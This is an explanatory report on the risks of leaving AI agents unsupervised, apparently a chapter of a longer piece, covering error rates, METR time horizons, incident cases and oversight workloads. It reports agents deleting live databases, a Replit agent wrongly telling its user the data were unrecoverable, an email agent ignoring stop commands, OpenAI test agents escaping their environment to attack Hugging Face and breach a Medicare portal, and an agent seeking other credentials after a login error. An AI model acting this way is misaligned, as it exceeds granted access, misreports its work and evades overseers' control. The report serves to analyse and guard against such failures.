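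Suppose tests catch nine out of ten mistakes and the agent then fixes them. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of getting through 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. If a reviewer also catches nine out of ten of the mistakes the tests miss, the agent has the same 90% chance over 1,000 steps. A check that works this well can help more than a somewhat better model.

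It works this well only if the reviewer and the tests miss different errors. Agents built on the same model may miss the same ones, and in the security test ALERT-BENCH self-review made the results worse. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the code will still pass. Bun had a better safeguard because its test suite existed before the port began. The suite contained more than a million checks, and Sumner reports that the agents skipped or deleted none of the tests.

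Even Bun's test suite missed some bugs. In one of the 19 regressions, an instruction that tracked files for live reloading was inside a check that Rust removes from finished versions of a program, so the feature worked in the developers' versions but broke for some users.

Errors in real runs aren't independent either. A wrong assumption on Friday evening can spoil all the work that depends on it by Monday, while some other mistakes don't affect the result. The table therefore shows why long runs need checks, but it can't be used to predict how often a particular agent will fail.

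### Why code suits long runs better than most office work

A programmer can run a test in seconds, before anyone uses the code, and the agent gets a fairly definite result. If the agent makes a mess, the programmer can restore an earlier version from version control (a record of every saved change). The agent can work on a separate copy all weekend without affecting customers. Porting an existing program is easier still, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. With an entirely new product, someone first has to decide what counts as correct.

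Little office work has all these advantages. An agent can check an invoice against an order and a delivery record, but it has no test for whether a reply will offend an unhappy customer. It may find out only after sending the reply, which it can't take back.

Monks nevertheless plans to use the same approach in social media and performance marketing. Agents there would act in response to events such as a new trend, a run of comments that need answers or a post doing badly. Ter Haar expects these agents to be able to check their work against engagement data, as the coding agents do against the requirements. One client, which he did not name, is due to move its social media work to the new arrangement early in 2027.

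Engagement is a poorer check than a software test. It can only be measured after publication, and an offensive post may attract more comments than a good one. Creative work is also hard to check. Agents at the agency Monks can produce 50 usable ideas in ten minutes, but when marketers ask for something bolder, perhaps five of the next 50 are any good, and finding them can take too long to be worthwhile. The agency relies on experienced people to choose. If those people work office hours, the agents can generate ideas all night, but nobody is there to select the good ones.

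### METR's time horizon

Companies often support claims about long-running agents with METR's time horizons, which are given in hours and are easy to misread as how long an agent can run. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming and related fields, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has an AI model attempt them and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

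METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, few of which are hard enough to test such a capable model.

Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than at 50%. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%. If the model had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of task length, as in the step calculation above, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or roughly an hour and a half, rather than 27 minutes. Models seem to fail some tasks even when they are short, so breaking a long job into half-hour pieces won't necessarily make it reliable.

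These figures don't measure how long a company can safely leave an agent alone. The 16 hours are how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works, and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR scores whether the model completed the task, so an attempt that stops without doing harm counts the same as one that would have deleted a customer's records.

Agents can do harm on short tasks too. A refund might take a clerk five minutes, which is well within the horizon of any recent model. But an agent that handles 200 refunds overnight and gets 99% of them right leaves the shop with two wrong ones. Whether the shop can leave the agent unsupervised depends on how much those two cost and whether anyone can reverse them.

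### How often people still have to help

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built the equivalent of an automated research intern. Yet over half of its successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, according to the Help Net Security article *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

This figure covers only successful tasks, so agents completed fewer than half of all attempted tasks without help. If 70% had succeeded, for example, fewer than 35% would have succeeded unaided. OpenAI's staff also know its models unusually well and can use the newest ones first, so an ordinary company with a less suitable task might well have to intervene more.

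The result doesn't contradict ter Haar, because Monks picked jobs with clear requirements, while research often involves changing the question halfway through. But it suggests that a company should find out how often its agents need help before letting them run overnight. An agent that gets stuck at 11 p.m. may wait until 9 a.m. for a two-minute answer, or spend those ten hours pursuing the wrong idea while the company pays for the tokens.

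### The hours at which agents actually work

There seem to be no published figures on how much work business agents do at night or at weekends. Anthropic has measured how long Claude Code works at a stretch, and surveys count the companies that use agents, but neither shows what time of day the agents work. A product that is available 24 hours a day may do nearly all its work between nine and five, because that is when people give it tasks.

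The closest thing to such data is the record of the Bun port, an unusual project at an AI company. Sumner published the hour of each of its 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes). By a count of that record, 24% fell between midnight and 6 a.m. Pacific time, close to the 25% expected if the agents had worked evenly around the clock. About 66% fell outside nine to five on weekdays. Those outside hours made up about 73% of the period, so the agents were slightly busier when people normally work.

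About 60% of the commits between midnight and six came on a single night, 6 May, when agents were fixing compiler errors. Commits are also a rough measure of work, since three of them in one hour on 4 May added more than 250,000 lines. One engineer cannot have stayed awake for all 11 days, so the agents presumably worked unattended for some of that time. But the agents were changing a separate copy of Bun, and none of their work entered the main version until Sumner merged it.

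## How fast unattended systems cause harm: cases from 2012 to 2026

When agents began wiping out one another's changes during the Bun port, Sumner was watching and could forbid the commands responsible. If nobody is watching, a faulty agent carries on until it finishes, runs out of things to damage or somebody stops it. If it does harm at a steady rate, the total is a simple product:

harm before the stop = harmful actions per minute × loss per action × time to stop

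Time to stop runs from a system's first harmful action until it no longer acts. It includes the time somebody takes to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the system. Software that works faster than a clerk takes more actions per hour, and leaving it alone overnight lengthens the time to stop, so both increase the total harm.

### A fault that starts at six on a Friday

Suppose the refund agent at the fictitious online shop develops a fault and sends a wrong £38 refund every five minutes. On a Tuesday afternoon, somebody might notice within 15 minutes, after three refunds worth £114. If the same fault starts at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, the fault runs for 63 hours and the agent sends 756 wrong refunds, worth £28,728.

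The real loss would probably be smaller, because fewer customers write at four on a Sunday morning than on a Tuesday afternoon. The factor of 252 applies only to faults that do harm at the same rate all weekend, and many faults don't. An agent that deletes a database finishes within the first few seconds, and the product then stops growing, however long the agent runs. The shop may keep losing money until somebody restores the records, but the formula doesn't include recovery time.

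A useful test for any real case is therefore how much of the harm somebody would have prevented by stopping the system after 15 minutes.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes on a Wednesday

The best-documented fast loss came from a trading program with no AI model in it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, bought and sold huge quantities of shares by mistake in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates brokers, and the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the accident happened:

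1. Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July it installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked his work.
2. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function. Knight had stopped using this function in 2003 but had never deleted it, so it was still present on the eighth server.
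3. The old function had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the function again. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it therefore kept buying and selling without a limit.

Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 89,000 a minute. The firm lost roughly $460 million, an average of about $115 per trade. A loss of that size on a single trade would not have worried anyone, but at that rate of trading Knight lost more than $10 million a minute.

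Knight also had an early warning. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and included an error message about the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If somebody had read and understood one, the firm could have fixed the server before it made any bad trades.

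Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account and realized something was wrong. The account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse because those servers then began running the old function too.

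Knight's losses built up over 45 minutes on a weekday morning, with staff at their desks, so having people present was not enough to prevent them. Staff spent most of that time deciding what to do and stopping the system, rather than noticing the problem. The system traded so fast that Knight would still have lost about $50 million if it had disconnected the router after five minutes, assuming the losses built up evenly.

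Only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small after trading began. The SEC already required brokers to have such limits under its market access rule, adopted in 2010. A broker's systems must block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

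Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short (sold without owning them). At the average rate these positions grew, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. A program that blocked further orders at that point might have kept the loss to a few hundred thousand dollars.

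The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under the market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight had a smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011. It tested its emergency systems over a weekend with test data, and one trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nothing while the market was closed, but the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after it opened. According to the SEC, Knight made changes to prevent that particular error but didn't consider whether its other systems could go wrong in a similar way.

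### Replit and PocketOS: deleted databases

Knight Capital's order router did its damage through millions of trades, but a coding agent with the wrong permissions can do serious damage with one command.

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds software from written instructions, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies. The agent was supposed to be developing a program, but it could also change the database that held real records. After the deletion, it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025) he recovered it himself. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the database had been restored from a backup and blamed the agent's claim on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Replit's staff worked over a weekend to start separating development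 databases from live ones automatically.

Lemkin lost less than he might have because he didn't believe the agent's message that the data were gone for good. An on-call worker who wakes at 3 a.m. to the same message might believe it and start rebuilding the data by hand. It's therefore risky to rely on an agent's account of damage it caused.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, wrote that in late April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it needed only one command to Railway, which hosted the data. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, the agent had found an access token (a kind of password for programs) that allowed it to do almost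 anything, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup. Its customers lost reservations and other records they needed for their weekend business. Some reports date the deletion to Friday 25 April, but that day was a Saturday, so it is unclear whether the deletion happened before or during the weekend. Crane says the deletion happened in the afternoon.

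Even someone sitting beside the agent could not have stopped this deletion halfway, because nine seconds is hardly long enough to read the command. A person could have prevented it only if the agent had needed their approval before running the command. Railway could have prevented it by refusing or delaying the deletion. In the formula, the number of actions was one, and the loss from that action was nearly everything the company had.

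Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway also extended a policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. The delay is sensible, but it is shorter than an ordinary weekend closure. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening, the wait ends at six on Sunday evening, 15 hours before the office opens, so the deletion could become permanent before anyone notices it. A company that closes at weekends would need a delay of at least 63 hours, and longer for public holidays.

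### Other reported deletions and outages

In a less certain case, a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. He has since removed the post, and nobody seems to have confirmed the story independently. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, he had asked the agent to rebuild a copy of his project. The agent wrote a clean-up program, which followed links from the copy to the original files and deleted those as well. It also destroyed the version history that he could have used to restore them, and he had no copy elsewhere. The agent noticed the mistake straight away and told him to stop and read its message, but the files and their history were already gone.

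In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her main email account after it had worked properly on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and carried on despite her commands to stop, as 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports. Yue noticed the problem quickly, but typing an instruction to the agent was not a reliable way to stop it. Cutting off its access to the account would have been safer.

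Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar deletion on a production server in October 2026, but the story is unconfirmed. Outages can also last far longer than the actions that cause them. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, says that an internal agent at Amazon's cloud business disabled part of a live system and that a service was down for about 13 hours. If so, most of that time went to the repair.

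RIAMO takes its headline figure from *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data security company Cyera. Cyera searched 7,246 public reports of incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, 344 of which concerned companies. In 188 cases, a company's own agents caused harm without any attacker or malicious employee. Cyera found real damage in 137 cases, and 65 of these, nearly half, involved deleted data. The agents almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask anyone to confirm dangerous commands.

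The high share of deletions probably reflects which accidents people talk about, though agents may also be especially prone to deleting things. A founder who loses his whole database in nine seconds has a good reason to write about it, partly because public attention may help him get it back. A shop with £28,728 of wrong refunds might find them on a Monday morning and quietly correct its accounts, or never notice them. Public reports therefore overrepresent sudden, total losses compared with slow ones. They also don't show how many agents worked without trouble, so nobody can turn Cyera's count into a failure rate.

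Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. The company sells software for controlling agents, and it can't be sure that people would have refused the commands. The estimate seems plausible for deletions, because only a good backup can reverse them.

### Hugging Face: 700 agents and a week's delay

Some of the clearest cases of late discovery come from OpenAI's test agents. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack began on Wednesday 8 July and peaked from Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July.

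The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts had assumed that one or two agents were involved.

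Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). That averages between two and three a minute over five full days, or about 25 per agent for the whole attack. This is far slower than Knight's 89,000 trades a minute, and a moderately large team of people could have matched that pace. But the agents could keep trying through four nights and a weekend, and they needed only a few attempts to work.

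OpenAI found out a week after the attack had ended:

- **Thursday 16 July:** Hugging Face made the attack public.
- **Friday 17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's own data.
- **Sunday 19 July:** one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert.
- **Monday 20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
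- **Tuesday 21 July:** it said so in public.

Late discovery caused far more of the damage in this case than speed did. At their average rate, the agents would have taken fewer than 40 of their 17,600 actions in the first 15 minutes. Someone who noticed the attack on the Thursday, or even the Friday, could have stopped it before its worst days. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

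The main problem was that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. The attack peaked over a weekend, but OpenAI also missed it on the three weekdays before and throughout the following working week, and the alert that led it to its own agents came on a Sunday. More staff on duty that Saturday would not have helped much unless they had something to look at.

These agents also differed from those businesses buy. OpenAI was running them without all the safeguards of its public products, and some could use far more computing power on a problem than any customer can. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. An invoice agent with a narrow set of tools is much less likely to attack another company, so the case is weak evidence of how often that would happen. But a business that receives no alert from its invoice agent could easily take a week to notice that something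 is wrong.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days until the first email

About three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent had accessed, without permission, a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its assigned task, researching public spending on medicine, was fairly ordinary. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

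The agent entered the portal at around four or five in the morning on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was late morning on Thursday 18 June in California, where OpenAI is based, so the agent's owners were at work while the portal's owners were probably asleep. A rule limiting agents to their owners' office hours would therefore not have kept this one away from Australian systems at night.

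The incident went unreported for almost 83 days, or 84 if counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

| What happened | Date in Australia | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | About 29 days |
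| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Almost 36 hours |
| Staff begin checking whether the weakness is real | 14 September | A weekend |
| They confirm it | 15 September | 1 day |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past runs by its agents and found that one had breached an Australian government health portal. Without that attack, OpenAI might never have discovered the breach. It then took about another month to tell the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

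The email arrived in the middle of the night, in an inbox that the agency's staff checked once a day. They saw it on a Friday afternoon and began verifying the claim on Monday. The agency has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but the warning went to a different inbox. Still, the weekend accounts for less than three of the days lost, and OpenAI's delays account for most of the others.

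The 83-day delay in reporting the breach seems to have caused little direct harm. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access or seen patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The breach itself was apparently short.

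But the delay had two less visible effects. The weakness stayed in a government system, where someone with worse intentions could have found it. OpenAI also started its July tests without knowing that one of its agents had already entered an outside system in June. An alert on 18 June would have given OpenAI almost three weeks to tighten its controls before the attack on Hugging Face, though it might not have used the time well.

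### Sunday 20 September and OpenAI's two pauses

Stopping one faulty agent is enough only if the others don't share its fault. After the July attack on Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) reports also reached four other services, OpenAI stopped a much larger part of its work. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it was still holding back its largest planned run. It did so partly because of the attack and partly because early tests suggested that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking.

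On Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have, and the company paused training again. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says that it contained the incident and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By that count, the pause began on the day of the incident.

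If so, OpenAI went from a breach to a broad halt within 24 hours, on a Sunday. In July it had needed 12 days just to discover that its agents were involved. This suggests that the new monitoring helped, though the evidence is the company's own account of one incident. The September breach may have been easier to spot.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. In some cases they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a trial review earlier in 2026, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but the two organisations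 had not verified the repairs.

By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of these incidents have no public account as detailed as the ones above, so the Medicare case could easily be unusual in how long OpenAI took to report it or in how little harm it did.

### What a stop after 15 minutes would have saved

The 15-minute test gives very different answers for the cases with reasonably clear timings.

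| Case | How long the harmful actions lasted | When the operator understood | Harm avoided by a stop after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Saw the positions at the opening but took most of the 45 minutes to find the cause | About $307 million of $460 million, if losses were even |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Within a day | None |
| Claude Code deletion (unconfirmed) | 103 seconds | Immediately afterwards | None |
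| Hugging Face | 5 to 6 days | A week after the end | Almost all |
| Medicare portal | Apparently brief | Up to 54 days later | Unclear |

The damage in the two deletions came from the speed of the systems, while most of the damage at Hugging Face came from late discovery. At Knight these causes are hard to separate, because a slower router would have given the engineers time to find the fault, and a rule for disconnecting it would have reduced the time they needed. Knight would have lost about $153 million even if the router had been stopped after 15 minutes, so quick reactions could not have replaced an automatic limit.

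Responding quickly therefore won't protect a company from every accident. Someone on call who answers within 15 minutes would greatly limit the damage from an agent that sends wrong refunds all weekend, but would be too late to stop one from deleting the accounts. To prevent that, the company has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without approval.

None of these cases is a clear example of the 63-hour weekend, in which an ordinary business agent goes wrong on Friday and keeps doing harm until Monday. Such accidents may be rare, or companies may fix them quietly. The factor of 252 is a sound calculation, but so far no well-documented business case supports it.

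The dates don't show that weekends are riskier either. Five of the incidents above have reasonably exact starting dates: Knight Capital, the Medicare portal, Hugging Face, PocketOS and the September breach. One began on a Sunday, and PocketOS's began on a Friday or Saturday. If incidents were spread evenly over the week, an average of between one and two out of five would begin on a weekend anyway. To find out whether weekends are worse, researchers would need to know how many hours agents work and how often they fail on each day of the week.

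## How supervision changed as agents ran longer

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent may rarely propose anything bad, or users may have stopped reading the requests. Either way, someone who has approved several hundred requests will probably look for a way to avoid them, and anyone who wants the agent to work overnight has to find one.

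As agents ran longer, people went from approving actions in advance to monitoring agents they could stop, and then towards checking the results afterwards. A person can now supervise far more work in an hour, but mistakes can go unnoticed for longer.

### From approving each action to checking the results

Anthropic measured part of this change in its February 2026 study of how people use agents. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

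Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though these users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who persist for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The longest turns had been growing, but they became a little shorter from mid-January 2026, perhaps because many new users had arrived. Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled.

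Among Anthropic's business customers, people had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

The figures on interruptions come from interactive sessions, in which a user has the program open. When an agent runs overnight with nobody watching, no one interrupts it, however experienced the user is. Claude Code also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offers a choice between approaches, in 12% it needs a password or some other access, and in 11% it asks for approval. If nobody is there to answer, an agent has to wait until morning or guess.

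By 2026 some developers had gone further, to what Osmani calls "management by exception". Software assigns agents tasks from a queue or a schedule, and people step in only when something fails. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described four steps of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third, where people already manage by exception. On the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

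### 24,000 actions in one night

Suppose a company has 50 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, and nobody watches them from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m.

- Actions overnight: 50 × 30 × 16 = 24,000
- Time to review them at one minute each: 24,000 minutes, or 400 hours

The company would need 50 people working a full day to review one night's actions before the agents started again at five. Even if software picked out only 5% of the actions for review, those 1,200 would take 20 hours, or a full working day for two and a half people.

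Reviewing the flagged actions during the night doesn't help much. They would arrive at 75 an hour, and a person who spends a minute on each can review 60. Even if the company kept one reviewer on duty at all times overnight, 240 actions would still be waiting for review at nine o'clock.

The workload depends on how well the software separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, replaces the human approver with a second model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

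If 24 of the 24,000 overnight actions were harmful, a filter with those error rates would block about 20 of them, along with 96 harmless ones. One person could review all 116 in under two hours. But about four harmful actions would go ahead, and nobody would have a reason to check them in the morning. The estimate of four is rough, because with only 52 test cases the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 28%.

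In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up", for example, has not necessarily agreed to a deletion. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

### Why watching is hard for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch for the rare failure. But even a motivated person can't watch for more than about half an hour when little happens on the screen. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand also lose the skill to do it, so they are least prepared when the automation fails and they have to take over.

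Supervising an agent can be hard for the opposite reason, because the screen never stops changing. Mitchell and colleagues connect Bainbridge's work to AI agents in four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them.
2. Its supervisor falls back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests.
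3. Because the agent does the work, the supervisor gets less practice at it and becomes a worse judge of whether the agent has done it well.
4. Developers may then train agents on her approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the next agents will learn to write smooth summaries.

They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own, and its four steps have unequal support. Studies of developers working with coding agents directly support the second step. The evidence for the third comes largely from other activities, including an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Bodkin and colleagues cite more closely related evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned a new programming library.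 Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. But the developers were all new to the library, and the experiments did not test whether an experienced clerk gets worse at judging invoices after a year of supervising an invoice agent. The fourth step is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call a "potential" loop.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user has to authorise a whole chain of steps. Anthropic's interruption figures give the objection some support, since experienced users seem to have changed how they supervise. But the study counted only users' interruptions, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed.

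Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust the agent too much.

They suggest that a supervisor write down her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, or review related actions together instead of one at a time. Employers could have her do the task without AI now and then, rotate her between jobs, and stop rewarding her for the number of cases she approves. Employers could also plant known errors in the agent's work, because otherwise a careful review and a careless one can look the same. If a shop slips 20 wrong refunds into the morning review and the clerk finds 12, the shop learns that the review catches about 60% of such errors.

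These measures take time, and planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. Nearly all the measures improve the attention of someone who is already awake. The exception is sharing long-running work between shifts, which requires paying for a night shift.

### Twice as much code and no more reversals

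Software companies were the first to see agents produce more than people could check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that have been accepted into the main version of the software.

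The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and kept rising with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the announcement, software was reviewing more of them than people were, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Yet developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. The company's acceptance rate also seems to have changed little, since counting only accepted pull requests gave almost the same result.

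The flat reversal rates are somewhat reassuring. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that the software missed, reversals should have become more common as people checked less. The new pull requests were also larger, so reversals per line of code probably fell.

But engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault in it. If fewer people read the code closely, more faults may stay hidden, and the reversal rate can remain flat while the code gets worse. Some faults, such as security gaps, may go unnoticed for a year, and the study ended in the month the company reached its target. An unchanged rate on twice as many pull requests also means twice as many reversals. Reviewing also teaches engineers how the code works, which matters when something breaks at 3 a.m. and the engineer on call has never read the code.

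The evidence from public software projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as output grew, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. The studies cover different projects and use different measures, and a large pull request can get more comments than a small one but fewer per line.

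Bodkin and colleagues propose a different way of checking work afterwards, the comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who may not use AI during the meeting. The team passes if its members together understand the design, what the code does and how they produced it. If they don't, they must stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it until they do. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything.

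The proposal is meant for companies that build advanced AI, but an ordinary company could similarly ask its accounts team on Monday why the agent paid a particular invoice. An audit looks only at a sample, so it can show that nobody is following the agent's work but may miss individual errors. It also works best when results are held until a release, and by Monday the supplier may already have the money.

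### Limits that work while everyone is asleep

A company that can't watch its agents can restrict them instead. Caps and narrower permissions reduce the harm an agent can do per hour, while alerts and automatic stops reduce how long that harm can continue.

The fictitious online shop could take away its agent's refund tool at six every evening and let it only look up orders and draft replies. Customers would have to wait until morning for their money, and staff would have to maintain two sets of permissions and remember public holidays. The restriction also works only if the agent has no other way to issue refunds. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its record of internal incidents, an agent got a login error and started searching the computer for other credentials. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found an access token in a similar way.

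Customers wait less under a spending cap. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to £500 between closing and opening. A faulty agent that sends £38 every five minutes would reach the limit after 13 refunds, in about an hour, and the weekend's loss would be £494 instead of £28,728. But if a delivery van caught fire and 30 customers had genuine claims of £38, 17 of them would have to wait until Monday. An agent that sends two wrong refunds a night would never reach the cap, so small, steady losses would continue. Limiting refunds to six an hour would halve the rate of loss from the agent that sends one every five minutes, but would not stop the loss.

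A shop could hold every refund its AI agent approves until ten the next morning, so that a clerk can cancel the wrong ones. Every customer would then wait longer for a refund, and the delay would prevent no mistakes if the clerk never reviewed them. Holding actions for review also doesn't work for urgent tasks such as shutting out an intruder.

Holding only irreversible actions for human approval takes less staff time. In its study of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic judged that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 24,000 overnight actions would include 192 irreversible ones, which one person could check in just over three hours. But almost half the calls in the study were for software engineering, where earlier versions are easy to restore. An agent that mostly sends emails and payments would take many more irreversible actions.

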